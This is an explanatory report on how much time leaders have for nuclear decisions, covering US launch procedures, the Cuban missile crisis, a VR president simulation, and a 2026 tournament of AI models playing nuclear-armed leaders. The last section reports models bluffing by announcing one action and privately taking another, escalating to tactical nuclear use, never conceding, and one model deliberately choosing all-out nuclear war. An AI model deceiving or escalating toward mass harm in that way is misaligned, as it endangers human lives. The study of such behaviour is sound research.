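# Institutional Designs That Lengthen Decision Time in Military Crises

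## How long leaders have to decide, and what sets the limit

Decision time runs from the moment a leader learns of a threat to the last moment at which a given response is still possible. In most military crises it lasts days or weeks, but it is much shorter in an attack by long-range nuclear missiles. The missiles cross from one continent to another in about half an hour, and a leader who wants to fire back before they land may have less than ten minutes to decide. Since the Cold War, governments and their critics have looked for ways to give that leader more time. Some governments have built command posts and submarines that would survive an attack, so that the leader can wait before responding. Other ideas include taking missiles off alert, setting up direct lines between capitals, and requiring the leader to consult other people first.

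Most public information about how many minutes leaders have to decide concerns the United States. Its president has sole authority over nuclear weapons and can order their use without anyone's consent. According to a primer by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for the US Congress, the president may ask military leaders for advice, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the order. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director quoted in the primer, called the system "designed for speed and decisiveness".

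### Why a leader would want to fire quickly

Deterrence means keeping an adversary from attacking by convincing it that it would lose more than it could gain. Between nuclear powers, that loss would come mainly from retaliation, so the adversary has to believe that even after its best first strike, the victim would still have weapons and someone able to order their use. A survivable force is one that an enemy cannot destroy in a first strike, and the main example is missiles on submarines at sea. Missiles in underground silos are more vulnerable because they cannot move and the enemy knows where they are.

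When sensors report an attack, a leader with silo-based missiles can launch on warning, which means firing them after the report but before the enemy's warheads land. US officials call a close variant "launch under attack." Launching on warning keeps the missiles from being destroyed in their silos but relies entirely on the warning being right. The leader can instead ride out the attack, which means waiting until the warheads have landed before deciding whether and how to retaliate. The leader would then be certain that the attack was real, but would lose many of the missiles and might be killed.

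Supporters and opponents of launch on warning both appeal to crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Supporters say the policy removes the incentive to strike first, since an attacker cannot count on catching the missiles in their silos. Opponents answer that a leader with minutes to think might start a war by mistake.

### The half hour, step by step

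Leaders' time to decide begins when the enemy launches. A missile from Russian territory takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one from a submarine closer to shore might take half that.

Satellites detect a missile launch first, because their infrared sensors register the heat of the rocket's exhaust. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes what ground crews do next, based on a 2011 US military instruction that newer rules may have replaced. The crews distinguish the launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare, determine whether the missile threatens US interests, and then notify the command centers. Designers can reduce false reports by accepting slower warnings, but they can't eliminate them. US commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed when short-range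 missiles are aimed at troops abroad, but they want near certainty about an attack on North America, which takes longer to establish.

Radar accounts for much of the limit on leaders' decision time. US procedure requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and ground radars, before an attack counts as a viable threat, according to Chambers, Warden and colleagues' *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (2019), a study required by Congress and carried out by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center working for the Pentagon. The radars, in places like Alaska, Greenland and Britain, cannot detect a missile until it has climbed above the horizon, so the second confirmation comes later than the first. Meanwhile, human analysts weigh the data against the state of the world, since a signal on a quiet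 day deserves more suspicion than the same signal during a war. Military personnel have three or four minutes to judge whether a warning is genuine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016).

If officers cannot dismiss the warning, they convene an emergency conference with the president, the defense secretary and senior commanders. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and one of the system's best-known critics, writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that this briefing may shrink to thirty seconds. The president will probably choose from a menu of prepared plans, which a military aide carries in a satchel nicknamed the football, and then confirms his or her identity with a code from a card.

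A launch takes only minutes once the president decides. The Pentagon's war room checks the code in seconds and, by Blair's account, needs a couple of minutes to send out an order shorter than a tweet. Crews in the underground launch centers compare the codes in the order with codes in their safes and finish their checklist in little more than a minute. As many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's decision. Submarine crews need about twelve minutes after the order arrives, according to *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* (Wright 2017). A 1975 RAND report, posted by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that silo missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Lewis points out in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that nobody can call the order back if the warning then proves false.

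### Why the estimates run from twelve minutes to two

The president's decision time is what remains of the thirty minutes after subtracting the steps before and after the decision. Analysts have calculated it many times, with quite different results. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, repeat a 2012 figure of "at most twelve minutes". Christopher Ford, a former US arms-control official, gives a more detailed calculation in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010). He estimates that about twenty minutes remain before impact once the North American air defense command has delivered its threat briefing. Sending the order and igniting the missiles takes five to ten of those minutes, which leaves the president perhaps ten.

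| Source | President's share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Lewis | At most 12 minutes | Deciding whether and how to respond |
| Ford | Perhaps 10 minutes | Deciding on a launch after the threat briefing |
| Congressional Research Service | Under 10 minutes | Absorbing the information, reviewing options and deciding |
| Wright | Under 10 minutes | Deciding, after a briefing that may last less than a minute |
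| Blair | 6 minutes or less | Deliberating and deciding in some high-threat situations |
| Lewis | 2 to 3 minutes at best | Weighing options and considering alternatives |

Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, contributed to both the highest and the lowest estimates, which suggests that much of the gap comes from what each one counts. The Congressional Research Service's ten minutes include the time a president spends taking in the news. Lewis's two or three minutes cover only the time left to think after officials have established that an attack is under way, which includes ruling out a false alarm. Analysts also allow different amounts of time for the launch sequence. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives planners' minimum as five minutes, which leaves twenty-five for everything else, including the president's part. Ford allows up to ten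 minutes for the same stage.

Flight time matters more than these other factors. Ford's calculation implies that about ten minutes of a thirty-minute flight have passed when the threat briefing ends. If detection and assessment took as long for a submarine-launched missile with a fifteen-minute flight, the remaining five minutes would barely cover the launch sequence, leaving the president no time to decide.

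These estimates are all reconstructed from written procedures and officials' accounts. Nobody has timed a real launch decision because, according to Chambers and colleagues, every false missile warning so far has been recognized as false before a president had to make one. Drills are the nearest substitute. Jimmy Carter joined a simulated missile attack conference on October 6, 1977, which the National Security Archive's *Ivory Item* (2024) identifies as the first such exercise to involve a president. The estimates also assume that the right advisers join the conference promptly. Blair reports that in the decade before 2018, exercises and real missile launches by North Korea and others triggered emergency conferences that key advisers often failed to join in time. Sometimes none of them did, which left the president with only the head of Strategic Command.

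### Who faces the deadline

A president has to decide within ten minutes only if they want to use weapons before losing them or fear losing the ability to give orders. No law requires a decision in that time.

According to Chambers and colleagues, the fear of losing weapons makes sense only if the weapons are under threat, cannot be moved to safety, and can be fired in time. Submarines on patrol are hard to threaten because current technology gives an enemy no good way to find them, and bombers can take off if the warning is long enough. Silo missiles meet all three conditions, but the pressure to fire them depends on the scale of the attack. If an enemy aimed at a handful of silos, the United States would still have hundreds of other land-based missiles as well as its submarines, and little reason to hurry. The pressure would be severe only in a massive strike that looked likely to succeed,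 which Chambers and colleagues consider extremely unlikely.

Command is harder to protect than the weapons. An enemy may target the president, the successors and the communications that carry their orders. A president who expects to be dead or cut off in fifteen minutes has a reason to act now, however many submarines are at sea.

Without those two fears, leaders have far longer to decide. Blair notes that submarines can wait months for instructions and that a decision to retaliate could in theory take days or weeks. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* reports that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Blair objects that in exercises, officers press the president for a fast decision, a practice known as "jamming". A president may therefore be free to wait under US policy while everyone else on the call expects a launch.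 An official critique from the Carter years conceded that a president could decide within a few minutes, but argued that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

Most plausible nuclear crises would not begin with hundreds of missiles in the air. Chambers and colleagues think the situation most likely to call for a prompt nuclear response is a regional war in which an adversary has already used nuclear weapons against the United States or an ally. Pressure to respond would build over hours or a few days, as commanders feared further strikes or allies began to waver, but the option would not expire at a fixed moment. A president might also consider destroying an enemy's weapons before the enemy could use them, and could have minutes or hours to decide, often on ambiguous intelligence. A president considering the first use of nuclear weapons, with no attack on the way, largely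 sets the timetable.

Leaders need extra time for different reasons in these two cases. When missiles are apparently in flight, the leader needs time to find out whether the attack is real. In a regional war, everyone knows that the explosion happened, and the leader needs time to work out what the enemy meant by it and how the enemy would react to a reply. According to the study, the risk of misreading a real war is greater than the risk of launching in response to a false alarm. Miscalculation in the study also includes cases where a president runs out of time and does not act when acting would have helped. More time does not always prevent these errors, because groupthink and bad assumptions can survive a week of meetings.

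### Time after a warning, and time over the whole crisis

So far "decision time" has meant the time after a warning. Ford's paper draws attention to another period, the time in a growing crisis before one side feels it must take a visible step that could convince the other that an attack is coming. This is the period that worries defenders of the present arrangements. Diplomacy happens during it, and a measure that lengthens the time after a warning can shorten it.

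The standard example is de-alerting, which means making reversible changes to weapons or procedures so that a launch takes hours, days or longer instead of minutes. A leader whose missiles need a day's preparation cannot launch on a warning, true or false, and has to wait to see whether an attack comes. Measured by how long it delays a launch, de-alerting provides ample time.

If two countries have both taken their missiles off alert and a quarrel between them turns dangerous, each has a reason to start re-alerting early, because it would be badly placed if the other finished first. Those preparations look to the other side like the run-up to an attack. In the resulting re-alerting race, leaders who might have had weeks to negotiate could feel forced to act in the first few days. A country that keeps some missiles always ready has very little time to decide after a warning, but less need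 to do anything alarming beforehand.

This argument is modeled on 1914, when German plans depended on winning major objectives before Russia finished mobilizing. The analogy is imperfect because moving armies by rail differs from re-alerting missiles in silos. But Ford notes that even Blair, a leading advocate of de-alerting, concedes that rivals might rush to re-alert in a crisis. Brown and Lewis, who want presidents to have much more time, share this worry and think that slowing the weapons without also changing the plans for using them could increase the pressure on a president.

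### What a short deadline does to advice from a machine

An AI advisor is an AI system that interprets warning data, forecasts an adversary's moves or recommends options to a leader, who still makes the decision. US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could improve the processing, checking and presentation of the resulting data.

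Questioning the advice uses up the same few minutes as everything else. A leader with three minutes can accept or reject an assessment, but can hardly ask which data it rests on or have somebody redo the analysis without the machine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first AI center, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. He expects it to be worst under time pressure and extreme stress. Falcone and colleagues suggest that this trust builds up because an algorithm may report only whether an attack is in progress, whereas an operator reading raw radar data can see how faint or odd a signal is. Since attacks almost never happen, the algorithm will be right every day that it reports none, and the people around it will come to think it more accurate than anyone has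 shown it to be. In a crisis lasting days or weeks, a staff could at least go back to the underlying evidence and argue about it.

### What to ask of any measure that promises more time

How much time does a measure add, and does it add that time after a warning or over the whole crisis? In which kind of crisis does it help? A measure that does nothing during a missile attack may still be very useful in a regional war. Does it weaken deterrence, either by reducing the state's ability to retaliate or by making rivals doubt that it would? How good is the evidence, given that much of it comes from drills, old documents and analogy? If an AI advisor has told the leader that an attack is under way, would the added time be enough to find out what that warning is based on?

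## The Cuban missile crisis: six days of secret deliberation

On October 16, 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He told the public six days later, when he announced a naval blockade. The crisis is the best-documented case of leaders who had days to decide in a nuclear crisis, because Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings and officials took notes at others. Most of his advisers began the week wanting to bomb the sites.

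Kennedy had days to deliberate because a U-2 spy plane had photographed the missile sites while crews were still building them, and because Moscow did not know he had discovered them. No missiles had been launched, and neither Kennedy nor his advisers expected a launch that week.

### From an air strike to a blockade

McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy about the photographs on Tuesday morning, and the main advisers met before lunch. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, saw two broad choices: the United States could bomb the sites quickly, or it could alert its allies and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and give him a chance to back down. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, wanted everyone to agree that any air strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire, since some would survive the strike and might be launched at American cities. By the end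 of the meeting Kennedy was mainly asking how much to bomb. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said in the transcript published by the JFK Library (1996), meaning a strike on the missile sites alone. He left open whether to add the airfields or invade.

The option Kennedy eventually chose came up that evening. In *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, McNamara described a middle course that combined open surveillance of Cuba, a blockade to keep out more offensive weapons, and a threat to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba made any offensive move. He said it had "some major defects", and the discussion returned to air strikes. McNamara also complained that nobody had thought through what would follow an attack, asking "what kind of a world do we live in?" after 50 or 100 sorties (single flights by single aircraft).

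Kennedy spent much of Wednesday on a campaign trip to Connecticut while about fifteen officials met without him. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) lists five versions of an air strike that military planners had produced by then. The smallest called for 52 sorties against only missile and nuclear storage sites. The largest called for 2,002 sorties as a prelude to invasion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed the smallest version because it would leave Cuba's aircraft able to hit back. The advisers also discussed a blockade in detail for the first time. That night George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote a memo comparing a surprise strike to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and arguing that it would disgrace the United States.

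On Thursday morning opinion moved toward more force. Analysts had found sites for longer-range missiles that could reach almost all of the continental United States. The Joint Chiefs now unanimously wanted an invasion, and McNamara told Kennedy that no smaller military action was worth considering. But participants objected that an air strike would kill several hundred Russians and that Moscow would probably respond, most likely by seizing West Berlin. Kennedy thought the European allies already considered Americans "slightly demented" about Cuba and would blame them for losing the city. Before the session ended, McNamara was leaning toward a blockade. Around midnight Kennedy dictated a note, which the National Archives includes in *Leaders in Crisis*, recording that opinions had "obviously switched" from a first strike to a blockade.

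The agreement broke down on Friday. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told Kennedy that a blockade was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich" and would lead to war on worse terms. Bundy reopened the case for bombing after a sleepless night. According to the minutes in Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he argued that a blockade would work slowly and would not remove the missiles already there. Kennedy had left for Ohio and Illinois, so Rusk divided the advisers into working groups to develop each plan. The Joint Chiefs had assumed that a blockade would require a declaration of war, but lawyers from the State and Justice Departments concluded that approval from the Organization of American States would be enough.

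Kennedy pretended to have a cold and flew back on Saturday. After a meeting of nearly three hours he chose the blockade, with an air strike on the missiles to be ready within three days. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to open with an offer to give up American missiles in Turkey and Italy. Kennedy refused to open with that offer, though he was willing to discuss those missiles later. Rusk suggested calling the blockade a "quarantine", which sounded less like war. Kennedy announced it on television on Monday evening.

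Several advisers changed position more than once during the week:

| Adviser | Tuesday and Wednesday | Thursday | Friday and Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundy | A small air strike | No military action | Air strike |
| McNamara | Several options, no clear choice | Invasion, then leaning toward a blockade | Blockade, then negotiation |
| Rusk | Air strike without prior negotiation | Contact Khrushchev first | Blockade |
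| Robert Kennedy, attorney general and the president's brother | Asks whether to invade and get it over with | A less violent first step | Blockade, then an air strike if building continued |
| General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Surprise air strike, no invasion | Invasion | Surprise air strike |

Kennedy and his advisers were considering a blockade within hours of their first meeting, but they needed the extra days to learn that the small, clean strike Kennedy first had in mind would not be small, and that a blockade was legally and politically possible.

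### Where the time came from

The time available for deliberation depended on how long the discovery of the missiles stayed secret. Edwin Martin, the State Department's Latin America chief, warned that the government would have to act immediately once the news was out. Moscow might also hide the missiles, threaten to fire them if attacked, or declare the sites a Soviet base. On Tuesday Kennedy guessed that the secret would last two or three days, while McNamara guessed a week.

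Keeping the deliberations secret until Monday took some effort. Bundy had already restricted intelligence about offensive weapons in Cuba to a small circle, and he proposed describing the White House meetings as budget reviews. Kennedy kept his public appointments and held two of the most important meetings in his living quarters, where reporters were less likely to notice the visitors. Bundy reported that pressure from the press was becoming intense by Saturday.

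Secrecy also limited consultation. Kennedy restricted how many State Department experts could know, and the allies who might suffer Soviet retaliation had no say. Rusk raised the allies' exclusion on the first day, and on the fifth he was still asking for time to consult them.

The Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, which people often credit with the deliberations, was formally created only after Kennedy had made the decision, as Naftali and Zelikow point out. He improvised the group that advised him, though much the same people met every day. Meeting without the president was also partly improvised. Bundy suggested moving to the State Department on Wednesday because more long sessions at the White House would attract attention. Kennedy's absence may also have helped the advisers argue freely, but this is hard to check because his recorders were at the White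 House. A clearer benefit was the written summary of the options, with about twenty unanswered questions, that his aide Theodore Sorensen brought to him at the airport on Wednesday evening. Kennedy stayed out of the discussion until the next day.

Starting with a blockade added more time. Kennedy expected to learn within a day or two whether the Soviets had stopped building, and he could still order an air strike if they had not. The blockade also gave Khrushchev time. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File*, Rusk told congressional leaders that the plan gave the other side "a chance to pause". Khrushchev needed it because messages between the capitals took hours, a problem that led to the hotline of 1963. John McCone, the CIA director, wanted to give the Soviets 72 hours to dismantle the missiles before the United States bombed them, but Kennedy's speech set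 no such limit.

### What the delay cost

Soviet crews kept working on the missile sites while the Americans deliberated. On Tuesday morning it was difficult to say whether any missile was operational, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* (1962). That evening, intelligence officers estimated that all the known missiles could be ready within two weeks. Naftali and Zelikow report that by Friday analysts had judged two sites operational, able to fire about 18 hours after an order. The CIA's script for Saturday's briefing listed eight missiles that could be fired, but the official record, JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), lists sixteen, perhaps because each launcher had a second missile in reserve. Kennedy expected about fifty by mid-December if nobody stopped the work, and he agreed that the threat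 was getting worse every day.

Under McNamara's Tuesday rule, the time for an air strike had run out before Kennedy decided. The supporters of bombing dropped the rule. When Rusk asked on Saturday whether the United States dared to attack missiles that were ready to fire, Taylor answered that leaving them in place was riskier.

A faster decision might not have avoided this. McNamara said on Tuesday morning that the military could strike within hours if it had to, but by evening he gave Saturday as the earliest date for a properly planned attack. The first sites were ready by Friday. A hurried raid would also have missed many of the missile sites, because the Americans knew of only three on Tuesday, five on Thursday and six or seven on Saturday, when their photographs covered more than 95% of the island.

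One risk that officials saw in waiting did not exist. LeMay warned that the mobile missiles would disappear into the woods after a blockade, and Taylor said much the same. The missiles were far too big to move into dense forest with all their equipment, but officials took several more days to realize this.

The extra days did not reveal that the Soviet Union had sent nuclear warheads to Cuba. On Thursday McNamara told Kennedy that every attack plan was based on Cuba having no usable nuclear weapons, and that the plans would have to change if there was any chance it had them. On Saturday McCone admitted that he did not know whether the warheads had arrived. The Soviet Union had sent 162, according to Time, and Washington learned of them only thirty years later. Some were for short-range tactical weapons that Soviet troops could have used against an invasion force. The Joint Chiefs, unaware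 of this, recommended on October 27 that the United States attack within 36 hours and then invade. More photographs would probably not have helped, as the CIA had told Kennedy not to count on ever seeing warheads from the air.

A longer crisis also left more time for accidents, and people far below the leaders could have started a war even while the leaders were being careful. On October 27, during the pause that the blockade was supposed to create, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot without permission from Moscow. The same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

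### Did the extra days lead to a better decision?

In a December 1962 interview, Kennedy said that if the group had been forced to act within the first 24 hours, it probably would not "have chosen as prudently as we finally did" (The American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*).

The tapes support Kennedy's main point. On the first day, before he could know how the crisis would end, he was planning to bomb. The tapes are much better evidence than his memory two months later, when the crisis had ended well and he was defending his own record.

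It is less clear how many of the days mattered. History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)* argues that Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs on Friday to reveal his decision, not to consult them. Bundy's private notes, however, record Kennedy asking him just after that meeting to keep the air strike option open. If Kennedy had settled on a blockade by Thursday night, three days were enough to change his mind, and the rest went into winning over his advisers and working out the details.

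The congressional leaders, who had not taken part in the deliberations, offer a rough comparison. Kennedy briefed them on Monday, shortly before his speech. Senator Richard Russell called for an invasion, and Senator William Fulbright, according to History News Network, argued that an invasion was less risky than a blockade. Kennedy believed that they would have agreed with him if they had spent the same five days considering the alternatives. The next day, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the file, October 23*, Russell accepted the plan, but only as a step toward taking the missiles out by force, and he still preferred an air strike and invasion.

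The Joint Chiefs are a problem for Kennedy's theory because they still recommended a massive surprise attack at the end of the week, after seeing the same photographs as the other advisers. Time gave people a chance to reconsider, but some kept their original view after doing so.

The outcome cannot settle the question either. Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to remove the missiles, and Kennedy announced on November 20 that he was lifting the quarantine (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1962). The blockade did not lead to nuclear war. The undiscovered warheads suggest that an air strike could have gone very badly, but nobody knows how Khrushchev would have responded to one, or how the crisis would have ended if Kennedy had had less time to decide.

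Kennedy also had a counterexample from his own presidency. In April 1961, after almost three months in office to think about it, he had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, a failed attempt by Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. He recalled in the December interview that his advisers in the executive branch had been unanimous "and the advice was wrong".

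## People and AI models deciding against a clock in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have to use simulations to study how deadlines affect nuclear decisions, because they cannot rerun a real crisis with less time. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built one in which a person plays the US president and has fifteen minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, built another in which AI models play the leaders of two nuclear powers, with a deadline in some games and none in others.

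### Fifteen minutes as president

Weiner and Kütt's virtual-reality simulation, The Nuclear Biscuit, takes its name from the nickname of the card that carries the president's launch codes. Weiner is a political scientist at American University in Washington, and Kütt works on disarmament at a peace research institute in Hamburg. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project, reports that they gathered data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021. They ran one experiment and two controlled observations, in which researchers record how people behave in a fixed setting.

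In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, the Guardian's Julian Borger (2021) describes what the player experiences. The player starts at the desk in the Oval Office, where a muted television shows a report on Russian troop movements. A siren goes off, and a military officer leads the player to an elevator down to the situation room. No advisers are waiting there; the national security adviser is still in traffic. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles launched from Russia, most likely aimed at America's missile silos, and that the attack would kill about two million Americans. A Secret Service officer talks over this about an evacuation helicopter. The clock showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds when a general appeared on screen and told Borger to watch it.

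The general warns that the United States will lose all its land-based missiles if the clock reaches zero. The military aide then opens the football and lays out three options on three sheets of paper, none of which offers the choice of not launching. The smallest is a strike on Russian missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases, which would kill 5 to 15 million Russians. A larger version would kill 10 to 25 million. The largest adds war industries and the Russian leadership to the targets and would kill 30 to 45 million.

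Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have produced the warning, and his aides said nobody could be sure. The national security adviser, who had joined late, remembered something in the daily briefing about the warning network fending off an attack. Borger rejected all three options and chose to ride out the attack and, if it proved real, strike Russia's remaining weapons. He had needed a few minutes to remember that a president can have the siren turned off, and he froze near the end of the countdown.

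Most players launched. Kütt told Borger that "only very few decided not to respond". Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a summary of a podcast interview with Weiner, puts the share who launched at two-thirds, even though the simulation had warned players about uncertainty and possible false alarms. The remaining third is more than "very few", which may be because Kütt was speaking in December 2021, when data collection was only just ending, or because some players responded without launching right away, as Borger did. The two-thirds figure is also rough, and Riles does not say how many people took part or whether the students and the professionals behaved differently. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited transcripts of the players' actions and follow-up interviews in a research archive, with release scheduled for December 1, 2025, so that other researchers can check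 the count.

Weiner told Borger that players wished they knew more, or thought something was unclear, but felt pressure to decide anyway. She suspected that some of them picked an option just to get it over with. According to Riles, Weiner also found that people fell back on learned language and institutional habits, and protected military assets before human lives. The general encourages them to protect the missiles first by warning what will happen to them when the clock runs out. A real president who lost those missiles would still have the submarines. In a seminar abstract published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt conclude that their results cast doubt on whether any president facing an incoming strike would decide as rationally as US policy assumes.

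The participants were students and policy professionals, not presidents, but presidents get little practice either. Borger reports that the researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic drill.

### How much of this was the clock

The short list of options may have pushed players toward launching as much as the countdown did. Weiner tested this in a separate survey experiment, described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some people saw only strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw an option not to launch. More people declined to launch when the list included that option, and the increase came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Weiner infers that they had wanted not to launch all along but did not think to ask for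 an option that nobody had offered. They may also have assumed that the list contained everything they were allowed to do.

A longer list of strike options can also make a launch more likely. The psychologist Paul Slovic, Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at US Strategic Command, and their colleagues surveyed people about a hypothetical war with Iran. Some people refused to kill 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon when that was the only strike available, but changed their minds when the list also included a strike that would kill two million, because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

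Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, want planners to print "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. A leader would have no more time to decide, but would not have to spend any of that time working out that waiting is allowed.

The two-thirds figure therefore does not measure the effect of the fifteen-minute limit alone. Players also heard a siren and had three sheets of paper that each proposed a strike, and an aide asked Borger how he would face the country if he failed to respond. A player with three hours and the same three sheets might also have launched. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to give some players more time and change nothing else.

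The simulation is better evidence of how quickly the time passes. More than two of Borger's fifteen minutes had passed before he was told to look at the clock, and for several more the siren drowned out the briefing. By most estimates, a real president would have less than ten minutes. Riles mentions seven or eight, which is closer to those estimates and may include only the time left after the briefing.

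### A crisis game for three AI models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes a tournament between three AI models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. The models led two fictional superpowers loosely based on the Cold War. One had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a risk-taking leader.

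In every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an action publicly and chose its real action privately, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. Over 329 turns, the models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, which Payne puts at roughly three times the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's ExComm.

Payne scored the actions on an escalation ladder with 30 options. He took the idea from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who pictured conflict as a series of steps from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. The models read a description of each option but never saw its score. The scores run from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for returning to the starting positions and 80 for major conventional operations, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. They are best read as a ranking, so a score of 900 does not mean twice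 as much harm as 450.

Four scores on the ladder mark nuclear thresholds. The table shows how often each model reached them:

| Score | What the model did | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or more | Nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations | 100% of games | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or more | Used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield | 86% | 79% | 64% |
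| 850 or more | Threatened strategic strikes, the kind aimed at an enemy's homeland | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000 | Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline. Payne recorded GPT-5.2's highest score in each game, and the median of these peaks was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in the games with deadlines. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude's median peak was near 850 in both groups, but it won all six of its open-ended games and only two of its six games with a deadline.

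GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war. The 14% in the bottom row of the table resulted from random accidents, which Payne added to imitate miscommunication, technical failures and unauthorized actions. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that model knew it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games, and accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. In one game the model had chosen a "final nuclear warning", with a score of 950. In the other it had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign, with a score of 725, and described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Payne still describes all-out war (a score of 1,000) as GPT-5.2's own choice in some footnotes, but he corrects this in the main text. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in a scenario about fear of a first strike.

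Under the accident rule, last-minute escalation is dangerous because a leader who has already escalated to 950 has almost no room for error. Even without an accident, a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes is an extreme choice, so the rule does not make GPT-5.2's behavior look cautious.

In 21 games, no model used any of the ladder's eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting positions, which made up about 7% of their choices. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

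### A deadline counted in turns

Payne admits in a footnote that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios. He built the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of adding them to some games and removing them from others. The scenarios with deadlines included a regime fighting for survival and a standoff in which each side feared a first strike, both of which are alarming even without a time limit.

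His answer is that GPT-5.2 changed in the same direction across several different scenarios:

| Scenario | Deadline | GPT-5.2's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance credibility | No | 125–250 |
| Shift of power between rivals | No | 175–450 |
| Competition for resources | Yes | 450–725 |
| Military standoff | Yes | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | Yes | 725–1,000 |
| Fear of a first strike | Yes | 950–1,000 |

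This is a reasonable answer, but the table also partly supports the opposite view. Among the scenarios with deadlines, GPT-5.2 escalated least in the competition for resources, where the stakes sound lowest, and its range there starts where its open-ended range ends. It escalated most in the scenario about a first strike. Stakes and deadlines could both have mattered, but it is hard to say more with only two games in each deadline scenario. Running every scenario many times, with and without a deadline, would settle the question, and this would be fairly easy because AI models can play thousands of games.

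Even a perfect version of this test would not capture how a short deadline forces a president to think faster. Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns in the game, and a model went through the same three steps on every turn. So GPT-5.2 did not have to think faster in the games with deadlines, but it faced a known final turn, after which a losing position became a defeat. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit, and two ended on it with nuclear strikes.

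A president warned of incoming missiles has too little time to check the warning, and the option to launch expires, as it did for GPT-5.2. Payne's results suggest that a losing player may take a huge risk at the last moment when it can still change the outcome. If leaders behave similarly, delaying the deadline by an hour would give them longer to think, but they might still gamble at the last minute. Removing the deadline, for instance by making sure that the weapons survive an attack, would address both problems.

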